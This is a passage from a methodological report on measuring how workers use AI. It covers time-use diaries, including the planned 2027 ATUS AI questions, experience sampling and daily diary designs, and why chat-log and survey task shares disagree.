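Some European diaries have also asked about devices. The United Kingdom's 2014–15 survey had a column in which people marked whether they were using a smartphone, tablet or computer in each time slot. A similar column for AI would show when people use it and what they are doing at the time. The British column can't show this because it doesn't distinguish between programs, and the survey predates ChatGPT by years. But European diaries record ordinary work in a main job as one activity, so an AI column alone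 wouldn't show which work tasks AI helps with.

### AI exposure and the longer workday

The survey has no question about AI, but it records each employed person's occupation, so researchers can compare workdays across occupations. Jiang, Park, Xiao and Zhang did this with American diaries from 2004 to 2023 in *AI and the Extended Workday*, a 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They gave each occupation an exposure score based on how closely AI patents matched descriptions of its work, then examined whether working time changed differently in occupations with high and low exposure.

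People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with about 2.2 more hours of work a week. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern for exposure to generative AI alone around the release of ChatGPT. They conclude that AI mostly complements workers, making an hour of work more valuable and easier for employers to monitor, and that employers and customers capture much of the benefit.

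It is fairly believable that the workday grew longer in these occupations relative to others, because people keeping diaries didn't have to estimate a usual week. Nobody mentioned AI to them either, so they had no reason to exaggerate their hours because of it. Whether AI caused the increase is much less certain.

The size of the effect is one reason to doubt it. In November 2024, almost a year after the last diaries in the study, American workers used generative AI for between 1.3% and 5.4% of their work hours, or about half an hour to two hours in a 40-hour week. An extra 2.2 hours a week is as much as the highest estimate of the average worker's total time using it. The comparison is imperfect because people in exposed occupations use generative AI more than average, and the study also covers older kinds of AI, such as sales-forecasting software. AI could also lengthen the workday indirectly,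 for example if managers expect more. But such a large effect would need an explanation other than time spent using chatbots.

Another difficulty is that remote work also spread over these years, and it affected exposed occupations more than others. Many exposed occupations are office jobs that people can do from home. In 2025, 51% of workers aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree did some work at home on the days they worked, compared with 19% of those with only a high school diploma. Working at home can lengthen the recorded workday if people start when they would once have been commuting, or answer email after dinner. Comparing each occupation with its own past removes permanent differences between jobs, but it doesn't remove changes that affected exposed jobs more than others.

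The exposure score is also the same for everyone in an occupation. Bick and colleagues found that such scores predict individual workers' AI use poorly, so many of the people the study treats as highly exposed may never have used AI. The study can't show whether those who did use it are the ones who worked longer.

The evidence on ChatGPT in particular includes only one full year of diaries, 2023, after OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. If 2023 was an unusual year for office work for some other reason, the change would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Diaries from 2024 and 2025 are now available and would allow a stronger test, especially since AI use at work has grown so much.

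Even if the finding holds up, it doesn't contradict the evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks. People may produce more in the longer day, which diaries wouldn't show because they don't measure output.

### The AI questions planned for 2027

On July 10, 2026, the government published the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Information Collection; ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026), a notice of plans to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey (ATUS). The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the bureau's reasoning that no federal survey yet connects people's use of AI with a detailed record of their activities. The new questions should show whether people have used AI tools, which tasks they use them for, how use varies between demographic groups and occupations, and how it relates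 to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure.

Interviewers would ask the questions for two years, starting in January 2027. The public had until September 8, 2026 to comment, and the bureau provided the full proposal only on request. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that in July the bureau was still seeking clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal surveys. When the Labor Department submitted an earlier set of questions, on leave and flexible work, the office allowed another 30 days for comments before deciding.

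Much depends on whether the questions concern the whole day or each episode. The bureau promises "activity-level detail", which suggests they concern each episode. But it also calls the questions a module, which in this survey means a short set of questions at the end of the interview that takes no more than five minutes. That would leave little time to ask about each episode in a day with 20 of them.

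The two can be combined. The survey's childcare questions also come after the diary, but the interviewer goes back over the day and asks which activities the person did while a child was in their care. An interviewer could ask about AI in the same way. Here are some example questions, not taken from the bureau's proposal, and what each could reveal about the analyst's invented day.

| Possible question | What the answer would show | What it would leave open |
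|---|---|---|
| Did you use AI yesterday? | The analyst used AI | Whether it was for work or for something else |
| During which activities did you use AI? | The analyst used AI while working from 8:00 to 12:00 | Which task it was for, and for how many minutes |
| Which work tasks did you use AI for, and how long did each take? | AI helped with a report that took two and a half hours | How long the report would have taken without AI |

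Researchers could learn a lot about unpaid tasks by asking whether people used AI during each activity. They could compare how long people spend on homework or job applications with and without AI, using durations that people reported before anyone mentioned AI. For paid work, asking about each activity would add little to asking about the whole day, because the activity would nearly always be "work, main job". Interviewers would have to ask people to describe their work tasks in their own words or choose them from a list.

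Adding a task list to a time-use diary would bring back the difficulties of task-list surveys, including choosing which tasks to include, but people would have a shorter period to remember. "Which tasks did you use AI for yesterday?" is easier to answer accurately than a question about what someone "regularly" does, and filling in the diary first helps people recall the day.

None of these questions alone would show what AI changed. People who use AI on a given day may work longer because they have more to do, which is also a good reason to ask a chatbot for help. Each person is interviewed only once, so researchers can't compare the same person's workdays before and after adopting AI. The new questions will also start too late to provide data from before generative AI spread.

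The bureau published the 2025 results in June 2026. On the same schedule, the first answers about AI would come out in mid-2028.

### How many diaries one occupation supplies

A sample of 6,100 people yields far fewer diaries for studying the work of a single occupation. If 60% of the people in the 2025 sample had a job, which is close to the share among American adults, the sample included 3,660 workers. Half of them described a weekday and half a weekend day. Work appears in 81% of the workers' weekday diaries, or about 1,480, and in 30% of their weekend diaries, or about 550. That makes roughly 2,030 workday diaries across all occupations nationwide.

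An occupation with 0.5% of all workers, or around 800,000 people, would supply about ten workday diaries a year, three of them from weekends. If an analyst in that occupation works on a monthly report on two of the month's roughly 21 workdays, about one of the ten diaries would fall on such a day. The two years of AI questions would yield about two diaries from days with work on the report.

Ten diaries are also too few to measure the length of the workday precisely. Suppose workdays in the occupation typically differ from their average by three hours, since some people work part-time and others stay late. To detect a half-hour change between two periods with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 280 diaries from each period. At ten diaries a year, collecting them would take 28 years before the change and 28 years after it.

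Researchers can get larger samples by combining occupations. Computer and mathematical occupations, which make up about 4% of employment, would supply about 160 workday diaries over two years. Assuming the same spread of three hours, that would be enough to estimate their average workday to within about half an hour. All workers together would supply around 4,000 workday diaries over two years, easily enough to compare AI use by education or age, or between weekdays and weekends, but too few to rank hundreds of tasks, as Bick and colleagues did with over 55,000 answers.

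Pooling more years of diaries helps with only some questions. Almost 20 years of diaries from before ChatGPT came out record how long people in each occupation worked, but they included no questions about AI. Unless the bureau enlarges the sample or keeps the AI questions after 2028, researchers will have only two years of AI data at the current sample size.

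## Experience sampling and daily diary studies

In experience sampling, researchers interrupt people during the day to find out what they do in eight hours of "work, main job". People don't have to reconstruct a whole day, and researchers can word the question so that a market analyst answers "checking the monthly report" instead of "working". Daily diary studies are cheaper, but their questionnaires usually ask about the day so far instead of the present moment.

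Researchers at the University of Chicago began using pagers for experience sampling in 1975. *Validity and Reliability of the Experience-Sampling Method* (Csikszentmihalyi and Larson, 1987) describes the usual procedure. People carried a pager for a week and received seven to ten signals a day. At each signal they filled in a form, which took two minutes at most. They answered the question "What was the MAIN thing you were doing?" and reported what else they were doing, where they were and how they felt.

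Most of this research was about moods and thoughts, but the method also suits studies of work. Csikszentmihalyi and Larson cite a 1971 study by Spencer, who used random time sampling to work out what interlibrary loans and photocopies cost a medical library.

### Random, fixed and event-based prompts

Random prompts suit research on how people divide their time, because participants cannot arrange their day around them. Researchers usually split the day into blocks of 90 to 120 minutes and send one prompt at a random moment in each.

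Prompts at fixed times, such as every hour or at the end of a shift, are easier for people to fit into their day. They work well for questions about a whole period, such as how productive the afternoon was. But if an analyst's team meets every day at ten and the prompt also arrives at ten, the answers will overstate how much of the job is spent in meetings.

In event-based studies, people report each time a specific event happens, such as opening a chatbot. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, explain that this design is best for rare events, which a random prompt would seldom catch. People have to remember to report the event, and the researchers have to define it clearly. Otherwise, a participant might not know whether to report an AI summary that appeared above search results.

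Like chat logs, event-based reports leave out the work that people do without AI. Random prompts include it.

### From moments to hours

Suppose the analyst works eight hours and spends 40 minutes using a chatbot. A prompt sent at a random moment has a 40/480, or 8.3%, chance of falling within those 40 minutes. Over many prompts, the share that arrive while the analyst is using AI will be close to the share of working time spent using it. This holds whether the 40 minutes are one long session or 20 two-minute requests.

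The same reasoning works for tasks. An analyst who works 168 hours a month and spends ten of them on the monthly report will be working on it at about 6% of prompts. If AI cuts the ten hours to two, the share falls to about 1.2%. Nobody has to time the task. One analyst gives too few answers to show such a change reliably, but several hundred analysts could give enough.

The share of survey prompts that arrive during AI use is a sound estimate of the share of work time spent using AI only if every minute of work has the same chance of a prompt. Suppose one person works four hours and uses AI for two of them, while another works ten hours without it. If each gets six prompts, about 25% of the prompts will arrive during AI use, although AI was in use for only two of the 14 hours, or 14%. Researchers can correct this by weighting each answer in proportion to the length of that person's workday.

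Researchers also have to decide what counts as using AI. An analyst may be in a meeting while an AI agent works on the report, or may be checking a draft that a chatbot wrote an hour ago. If the analyst is asked only about using AI right now, the answer could be no in both cases, and delegated work would hardly show up in the results.

A better question would be whether AI has done any part of the current work, and how much. The analyst checking the draft would then answer yes. But the answers would still omit any task that AI has taken over completely, as they do in task-list surveys.

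Random prompts are good at catching time that people forget or would not think to mention. Csikszentmihalyi and Larson compared them with time-use diaries and found that activities ranked in almost the same order of frequency under both methods, with a correlation of 0.93. But people were idle, for example staring out of the window, at more than 5% of prompts, and the diaries had no category for this. Prompts could therefore reveal some of the leisure on the job that diaries record as work. The analyst could respond to a prompt at 4:40 p.m. by reporting that they were reading the news, provided they trust the researchers not to tell the employer.

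### How precise the results would be

In a hypothetical study, 200 workers get six prompts a day for ten workdays, or 12,000 prompts in total. If they answer 70% of them, the researchers have 8,400 answers, an average of 42 per worker. If workers report using AI in 8% of those answers (672), the researchers would estimate that the average worker uses AI for about 3.2 hours of a 40-hour week.

If the answers were independent of one another, the margin of error would be

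1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 8,400) ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

But answers from the same person tend to be alike. Someone who uses AI heavily will say yes many times, and someone who never uses it will say no 42 times, which adds little after the first few answers. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (42 − 1) × 0.2 = 9.2.

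The 8,400 answers are then only as precise as about 913 independent ones, and the margin of error rises to 1.8 points. The true share could be between 6.2% and 9.8%, or about 2.5 to 3.9 hours a week.

The assumed correlation of 0.2 could be too low. In *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace*, Hai, Long and colleagues asked Chinese hotel and tourism workers every day how much they had worked with generative AI. Only 29.8% of the variation in their answers was between days for the same person, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between one person's days. Single moments should vary more than whole days, because even a heavy user spends many minutes without AI. But if the correlation were 0.7 for moments too, the margin of error would be 3.2 points.

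Because each person's answers are so alike, recruiting more people helps much more than surveying the same people for longer. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, running the study for 20 days instead of ten would only reduce the margin of error from 1.8 to 1.7 points. Spreading the original 12,000 prompts over 400 workers for five days each would reduce it to 1.3.

Estimates for individual tasks would be much less precise. Spread evenly over O*NET's 37 general work activities, the 672 moments of AI use come to about 18 per activity. An average activity would have about 227 answers in all, so the estimate that AI is in use 8% of the time would have a margin of error of at least 3.5 points, before allowing for similar answers from the same person. O*NET's intermediate level would have two moments of AI use per activity, and its detailed level would have one for every three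 activities. Getting an average of 100 moments of AI use for each general activity would take about 1,100 workers.

One way around this is to study a single occupation. If all 200 workers were market analysts with the same ten main tasks, the study would record about 67 AI moments per task, enough to tell heavily assisted tasks from the rest, though only for market analysts.

### Reconstructing the day afterward

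Answering six prompts a day for two weeks is a lot to ask of participants. In 2004, Kahneman and colleagues proposed the Day Reconstruction Method as a less demanding substitute. As Cobb and Gross describe it, people divide the previous day into episodes, give each a short name such as "commuting to work", and answer questions about each one. The method avoids interrupting them, and because their answers cover the whole day in order, researchers also learn how long each activity lasted.

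To study AI at work, researchers could limit the reconstruction to working hours and ask people to start a new episode whenever they change tasks. The analyst might divide the morning into "answered email" and "monthly report", then say whether AI did any of the work in each. This would separate tasks that the American Time Use Survey puts under one code.

A single request to a chatbot is much shorter than an episode. The usual instructions tell people that episodes typically last from 15 minutes to two hours, and in an experiment by Cobb and Gross the average was about 94 minutes. A two-minute request would go unrecorded unless the questionnaire asked about AI separately for each episode.

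The experiment randomly assigned 17 people to random prompts, event-based reports or reconstruction the next day. Episode lengths differed significantly between random prompts and reconstruction, which Cobb and Gross say may mean that people time their activities less accurately the next day. This is weak evidence, because the experiment had so few people and covered only one day for each. People were no more satisfied with reconstruction than with the prompts, although reconstruction is meant to be easier. Most of the earlier comparisons that Cobb and Gross review are about moods. In several, both methods gave similar results, but Lucas and colleagues concluded that researchers can't safely assume the two give the same information.

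A single survey question about how long people spend on an activity is the least demanding option. In *Measuring Time Use in Surveys*, Sonnenberg, Riediger and colleagues (2011) asked 433 people aged 14 to 86 such questions and also prompted them by mobile phone over three weeks, collecting an average of 54 moments from each. They concluded that short questions are good enough for long activities, such as paid work, but could not say which method was more accurate for short and sporadic ones.

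If someone spends 15 minutes of a 16-hour day on an activity, there is a 43% chance that none of 54 random prompts will catch it. When that person's survey answer disagrees with the prompt data, the error may well be in the prompt data. AI use is often short and sporadic, so the good result for paid work may not hold for it. Averages over many people are a fairer test because the gaps in individual records even out.

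### Daily studies of AI at work

Several recent studies have surveyed workers daily about AI, mainly to learn how it affects their feelings and performance. Most compare each person's days with that person's own average, so a worker who always uses AI a lot and always enjoys the job can't create a correlation between the two.

*Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) covers 173 US employees over ten days. On days when people felt they had more AI-supported work, they were more likely to see it as a challenge, and then reported more innovative work and more changes to how they did their tasks. But they also saw it as an obstacle, which went along with fear of being replaced and cynicism about their employer. People who thought well of AI systems were less likely to see AI-supported work as an obstacle.

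Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, also found mixed effects, in this case from AI tools that support workers instead of replacing them. On days when employees used these tools often, they gained more knowledge and then performed better. But frequent use also overloaded them with information, which hurt their performance and their recovery at the end of the workday.

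Hai and colleagues tested whether working with AI was linked to taking shortcuts at work. On days when workers rated their collaboration with AI one point higher than usual on a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of disconnection from work about 0.14 points higher. Workers who felt disconnected were more likely to admit to shortcuts, such as altering performance figures. The link between AI and disconnection was clear only among people whose jobs demanded a lot of digital skill.

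Comparing a person's days with one another doesn't account for everything else that differs between those days. Someone may use AI more before a deadline, when work is also more stressful and shortcuts are more tempting. Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, tried to establish at least the order of events among 260 Chinese design students. Using AI more than usual on one day predicted slightly more confidence the next day, but confidence predicted the next day's AI use a little more strongly.

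Random assignment deals with this problem better. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Dear Diary*, combined a randomized trial of AI coding tools at a large software company with a three-week diary. Regular use made developers see the tools as more useful and enjoyable but did not change how much they trusted the code. Of the participants, 84% reported positive changes in their daily work practices, and some used the tools in place of web search. These results describe opinions and habits but don't show how many hours of work the tools replaced.

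An early study, *If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues, 2024), followed 21 young professionals on a full-time course while they prepared an industry report. The participants used ChatGPT on 86 of the 182 days they recorded. They gave high ratings for feeling productive on 65% of those 86 days, but for a sense of accomplishment on only 35%. Some felt that the work was no longer theirs.

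| Study | People | When they answered | What they reported about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* | 173 US employees | Daily for ten days | Amount of AI-supported work that day |
| Shao and colleagues | Employees using AI tools | Daily | How often they used AI that day |
| Hai and colleagues | 229 hotel and tourism workers in China | 3–4 p.m. and 5:30–6:30 p.m. on five workdays | Ratings of AI's part in the day's work, from "never" to "all the time" |
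| Li and colleagues | 260 design students in China | Once a day for 14 days of classes | Ratings of AI use that day |
| Butler and colleagues | Developers at a software company | During a three-week diary | Usefulness, enjoyment, trust and changes in their work |
| Kobiella and colleagues | 21 young professionals on one course | From 6 p.m. each weekday for two weeks | Whether they used ChatGPT that day, with written comments |

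Hai and colleagues call their method experience sampling, but their participants answered at two fixed times and rated the day so far, which makes it a daily diary study as this report uses the term. The ratings can't give a share of working time, because a four on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any number of minutes. Participants answered the question about AI at three in the afternoon, so the ratings also missed any AI use later that day.

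### Recording the task

A rating of how much AI someone used doesn't show which task they used it for. The hotel and tourism workers managed bookings, answered common questions, dealt with complaints and recommended services, but they rated statements such as "Today at work, GenAI participated in my problem-solving process". A worker who let AI write every standard reply could give the same rating as one who asked it for advice on one difficult guest.

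The written comments that Kobiella and colleagues collected are more informative about delegation. One participant said that ChatGPT saved "the whole 0 percent to 40 percent part", leaving the rest to do by hand. The same person described getting, on the fourth attempt, a script that needed no changes. Both days might score the same on a scale of AI use, although the participant handed over the whole task only on the second. But 21 people are too few to show how common either kind of day is.

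Some studies ask people to record each time they use AI. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), ten people who used several AI models logged every use for four days, including the model, the reason for choosing it and what they asked. Unlike one company's chat logs, these records cover every platform a person uses. Diefenbach et al. asked 32 students to keep a diary of their encounters with AI for ten days, without prompting them to make entries. Both designs depend on people noticing that they are using AI and making the effort to report it.

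Researchers can also study what happens when people stop using AI. Oh et al. (2026) recruited 11 frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and studied the gaps that appeared in their work. Such gaps point to tasks that depended on AI, and people may not think of these tasks when they list what they use it for. However, the researchers chose people who relied heavily on these tools, and four days may not be long enough for them to return to old ways of working.

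Random prompts could also record the task, but people describe the same activity in different ways. Csikszentmihalyi and Larson point out that one person might report typing at a desk, another helping the boss and a third waiting for five o'clock. They sorted answers into 154 activities, on which two coders agreed 88% of the time. For most analyses they combined these into 16 groups, which raised agreement to 96% but put most paid work into a single group called "working at work".

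A list of tasks would avoid much of this coding. Before the study, the analyst could mark which O*NET activities belong to the job, as in Bick and colleagues' survey. Each prompt would then show only those activities, with space to add any that are missing, and ask whether AI did none, some or most of the work. Answering would take well under two minutes.

### When people don't answer

People are most likely to miss a prompt when they are busy, and they may use AI more or less than usual then. Suppose workers are busy half the time and use AI in 12% of busy moments and 4% of quiet ones, for a true average of 8%. If they answer 50% of prompts at busy moments and 90% at quiet ones, the response rate is 70%, as in the invented study, but only 6.9% of their answers will report AI use. Sending more prompts would not fix this, because people would still miss more of them when busy.

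A response rate of 70% is realistic. Employees in *A Diary Study on Anticipated Leisure Time* received three short questionnaires a day for one working week and answered 63% of them. In the early pager studies, people answered an average of 80% of signals. In the invented study, 3,600 answers are missing. If none of those moments involved AI, the true share of moments involving AI would be 5.6%, and if all of them did, it would be 36%. Neither extreme is plausible, but choosing a figure between them requires an assumption about what people were doing when they didn't answer.

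Researchers can reduce the problem of missed signals by letting people answer a little later about what they were doing when the signal came. In a German study that Csikszentmihalyi and Larson cite, people answered half of the signals immediately and 90% within 18 minutes. Most studies discarded answers that came more than 20 minutes late. Researchers can also ask about the missed moments in a short questionnaire at the end of the day. Calendars and computer records can show whether those moments were unusually busy, and researchers can then give more weight to answers from similar moments.

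### Jobs without a phone or desk

Some workers, such as surgeons and bus drivers, can't safely fill in a form while working. Even where answering is possible, the method suits office workers best. Csikszentmihalyi and Larson report that 75% of eligible clerical workers and technicians volunteered and completed the study, but only 12% of unskilled manual workers volunteered, and half of those filled in fewer than 30 forms. Among participants, managers answered 92% of signals and manual workers 73%.

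Studies that send prompts by email also over-represent office workers by design. The Belgian employees in the first study of *I Am So Tired* received a short survey at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., which was practical because they all had a computer for their job. If office workers use AI more than others, as task-list surveys have found, a study limited to them will overstate use in the whole workforce.

People who can't stop work could wear a watch that vibrates at random moments and records when it did, then report at their next break what they were doing at those moments. If even that is too much, an observer could note their tasks at random moments, or an interviewer could help them reconstruct their shift afterward. Observers are expensive, though, and can't always tell whether a nurse looking at a screen is reading a colleague's note or an AI-written summary.

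Most of these studies also rely on people who are easy to recruit. Hai and colleagues used personal and professional contacts to find participants from companies that had already adopted AI. Kobiella and colleagues recruited all of their participants from one course. In *A Diary Study on Anticipated Leisure Time*, employees could choose a typical week to take part, which leaves out unusual weeks when they might work quite differently.

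Such samples are adequate for comparing a person's days, but not for estimating how many workers use AI or for how long. For that, researchers would need to invite people at random, for example from an existing panel that recruits by home address, and assign them random weeks. They could then compare people who take part with those who refuse, using data the panel has already collected on both. This works best if everyone on the panel has been asked about AI beforehand, because people who are keen on AI may be more likely to join a study of it.

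### Short uses of AI

A two-minute request once a day takes up about 0.4% of an eight-hour workday. A worker who answers 42 random prompts has only a 16% chance of being prompted during such a request at least once. The average time spent using AI, estimated over many workers, would still be about right, but five out of six people with this habit would look as if they never used AI. Random prompts are therefore much better for measuring how much time a group spends using AI than how many people in it use AI.

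Asking at each prompt whether people have used AI since the last one would catch most short uses, but people would have to remember the past hour or two. Software can also trigger the question. Dscout, a company that sells research tools, asked about 2,000 people to take part just as they arrived at an AI website. With this method, people don't have to remember to report anything, but it misses AI built into other programs and anything people do on a device without the software.

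The two kinds of prompt work well together because random prompts would show how the analyst divides the day among tasks, including those done without AI, and triggered ones would show what each short request was for. Recordings could add detail. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a study at the software company SAP that combines questionnaires with recordings of developers' screens, mouse movements and typing during normal work.

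### Questions that change the answers

Answering questions about AI six times a day may lead people to use it more. The young professionals in Kobiella and colleagues' study attended an hour-long introduction with advice on writing prompts, and the researchers made sure everyone had an account. Both probably raised the share of days on which they used ChatGPT. One of the SAP study's research questions is how taking part affected developers' later use of AI.

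If answering yes to a question about AI use leads to five more questions, people in a hurry may also learn to answer no. AI use would then seem to fall during the study. Frequent prompts can also wear people down. By the end of the week, 32% of American adults in the early pager studies found the signals disruptive or annoying, and people felt more constrained in the second half of the week than in the first.

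Researchers can make every answer lead to the same number of questions, and ask about AI alongside spreadsheets, search engines and colleagues. They can check for drift by comparing answers from the first days with those from the last. In the pager studies, adults divided their time among activities in much the same way in both halves of the week, which suggests that the signals didn't much change how they spent their time.

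A stronger check on whether survey prompts change AI use is to randomly assign people to many prompts, few prompts or none, and compare their AI use in computer records that cover all three groups. If the group with many prompts uses AI more, the difference shows how much the prompts increased use.

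## Why chat logs and surveys rank tasks differently

Most of the evidence on which tasks people use AI for comes from chat logs and task-list surveys, because few experience-sampling studies record the task. Results from the two sources differ widely. Editing written material is the most common activity in OpenAI's chat data, at 15% of messages, but it makes up 0.1% of the tasks that workers do with AI in the Real-Time Population Survey.

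### The same 332 activities in four sets of data

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot across O*NET's 332 intermediate activities. They left out Gemini because Google hasn't published its figures for individual tasks.

Chat logs measure the share of chats that involve each activity, while the survey measures the share of workers who use AI for it. To make the two comparable, the survey results were converted by counting every case of a worker using AI for a task and calculating what share of those cases belongs to each activity. If 1,000 workers report 950 such cases and 39 of them involve directing operations, that activity's survey share is 4.1%.

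OpenAI's data already sort conversations by intermediate activity, but Anthropic's sort them by task statement. Bick and colleagues therefore divided each statement's conversations equally among the detailed activities that O*NET links to it, then added these up to get totals for intermediate activities. For Copilot, they used Microsoft's labels for what the user was trying to do. The labels for what the AI did gave similar results.

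| Pair | Correlation, 332 activities | Rank correlation, 332 activities | Correlation, 37 general activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

An ordinary correlation depends on the size of each activity's share, so a few very common activities can dominate it, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the activities. The rank correlations are higher because the sources agree moderately well on which activities are more common, but disagree about how much of all AI use the most common ones make up. Some of the agreement on order is expected, since activities such as driving trucks should rank near the bottom in any source.

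The ten most common activities make up 53% of use in the ChatGPT data, 46% in the Claude data and 61% in the Copilot data, but only 22% in the survey. The next table lists the leading activity from each source, with activity names shortened.

| Activity | Workers in occupations that list it | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written material | 2.4% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
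| Designing computer systems | 11.5% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

To find out which activities cause the disagreement, Bick and colleagues squared the gap between the survey share and the chat share for each activity, then summed the squares. Each platform's leading activity alone accounts for a large part of the total: 50% for ChatGPT, 61% for Claude and 64% for Copilot. The ten largest gaps together account for 87% to 93%. Squaring makes the disagreement look more concentrated, because one gap of 15 percentage points counts as much as 225 gaps of one point. Still, a few very common activities contribute most to the disagreement.

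### What a chat share consists of

Chat shares and adoption rates would differ even if every chat had the right label. Suppose people complete N pieces of work. A share ω of them belongs to a given task, which makes ω × N pieces. People use AI for a share a of those, or ω × a × N. If each use takes n chats, the task produces ω × a × n × N chats. Dividing by the chats for all tasks removes N:

chat share = (ω × a × n) / sum over all tasks of (ω × a × n)

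A task's share of chats is therefore proportional to its share of work, times its adoption rate, times the number of chats per use. In the following example, some of 1,000 pieces of work belong to two invented tasks, and people do the rest without AI.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work (ω) | 20% | 4% |
| Adoption rate (a) | 20% | 50% |
| Chats per use (n) | 1 | 10 |
| Pieces of work | 200 | 40 |
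| Pieces done with AI | 40 | 20 |
| Chats | 40 | 200 |

Task B gets five times as many chats as task A and has an adoption rate two and a half times as high, but people use AI for it half as often. A researcher who had only the chats couldn't work out how the two tasks compare in adoption rate or frequency of AI use.

The number of chats per use depends partly on the product and the user. A blog post takes many more prompts in an ordinary Claude chat than in Claude Code. Iscenko and colleagues found that people who wrote to Gemini in English in countries where it isn't the main language needed 9% to 12% more turns for similar activities.

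These differences also affect estimates of output. If every use took the same number of chats, the output identity could use chat shares in place of task shares and adoption rates:

gain in output = overall adoption rate × sum over all tasks of (chat share × g)

Suppose AI-assisted work on task A makes up 4% of all work and AI-assisted work on task B makes up 2%. If AI raises productivity by 10% in task A and 50% in task B, the true gain in output is 0.04 × 10% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.4%. Now suppose task A accounts for one sixth of chats and task B for five sixths. Estimating the gain from chat shares gives 0.06 × (1/6 × 10% + 5/6 × 50%) = 2.6%, nearly twice the true gain. This estimate also requires knowing that AI is used for 6% of all work, which can't be calculated from chat logs because they leave out work done without AI.

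The survey counts each worker once per task, however often they do it. When researchers compare chat logs with the survey, "chats per use" must therefore include all of a worker's chats about a task, whether they write one report a month or 30 emails a day.

### When the classifier doesn't know the user's job

Bick and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from the labels. Many O*NET activities combine what a person does with why they do it. If the analyst pastes two paragraphs of the monthly report into a chatbot and asks for clearer wording, this is part of preparing a research report in O*NET's terms. But a classifier normally has only the text of the chat, not the user's occupation, so it may well assign the label "Edit written materials or documents".

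O*NET lists editing as a separate activity only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of American workers. Many more people edit, but for most occupations O*NET includes editing in a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

Their second example is an economics professor who asks AI to help analyze data for a research project. The request belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the ten most important activities for economics professors, which covers everything from brainstorming to cleaning data and working with coauthors. A classifier could easily pick "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns" instead, an activity O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

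By contrast, activities that O*NET defines by their purpose rank higher in surveys than in chat logs. Directing an organization's operations has the largest survey share but hardly appears in the chat logs. When managers use a chatbot for this work, they usually ask for a memo, a schedule or a summary of complaints, and a classifier is likely to label the request as writing or gathering information.

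Bick and colleagues call this over-classification into generic activities, meaning that these activities are assigned more chats than they would be under O*NET's definitions. The analyst did ask for editing, so the label correctly describes what the AI did, but it is wrong about which part of the analyst's job the AI helped with.

### How much of the disagreement the labels explain

The survey showed each worker only ten tasks, which may hide generic activities. This limit lowers editing's share in the survey, but it can't account for most of the gap with ChatGPT. Editing is listed for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. If all of them edited, and 45% used AI for it, as in the survey, about 1.1% of all workers would use AI for editing. Workers marked an average of 4.7 tasks, and the published distribution of adoption rates implies an average rate of about 20%, or roughly one AI-assisted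 task per worker. Editing would then make up about 1% of AI-assisted tasks, far below the 15% for ChatGPT.

Differences in chats per use also don't plausibly explain the gap for editing. To turn a survey share of 0.1% into a chat share of 15%, a worker who uses AI for editing would have to send about 150 times as many messages about it as people send about the average AI-assisted task. Unusual users wouldn't be enough to explain it either, because even if workers in occupations that list editing used ChatGPT for nothing else, they would have to send six times their share of all messages. The labels are the best explanation here, though personal messages may also contribute if some get past the filters, since people edit plenty of text outside work.

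Classifier error is a less convincing explanation for Claude. Designing computer systems has a chat share of 16.7%, about eight times its survey share of 2.0%. In Anthropic's survey of its users, computer and mathematical occupations were seven or eight times as common as in the American workforce. That difference could explain much of the gap without any labeling errors, and programmers may also send more chats per use than other people. This activity accounts for 61% of the squared disagreement with Claude, so the classifier may not be the main problem in that comparison.

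Microsoft collected the Copilot data in 2024 from a chatbot connected to its search engine, Bing, and that connection is probably part of why people often used it to gather information. Obtaining information about goods or services also had a share of at least 7%, but that sounds a lot like shopping, which a survey of work tasks would leave out.

Editing also makes up 15.1% of use in the ChatGPT data, but 3.7% in the Claude data and 1.6% in the Copilot data. If the only problem were that the classifiers didn't know the user's job, they should all have overstated editing by similar amounts. Differences in method may contribute to the gap. For example, the Claude data splits conversations equally among linked activities, which could lower editing's share.

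Bick and colleagues argue that a few generic activities have absorbed chats from many specific ones. As further evidence, they report that the gaps between chat and survey shares are more concentrated among the activities that chat logs overstate. One activity accounts for 59% to 71% of the total squared gaps in that group, compared with 22% to 30% among the activities that chat logs understate. But no activity has a survey share above 4.1%, so chat logs can't understate any activity by more than 4.1 points, while they can overstate one by much more. The pattern would therefore appear whenever chat shares were more concentrated than survey shares, whatever the reason.

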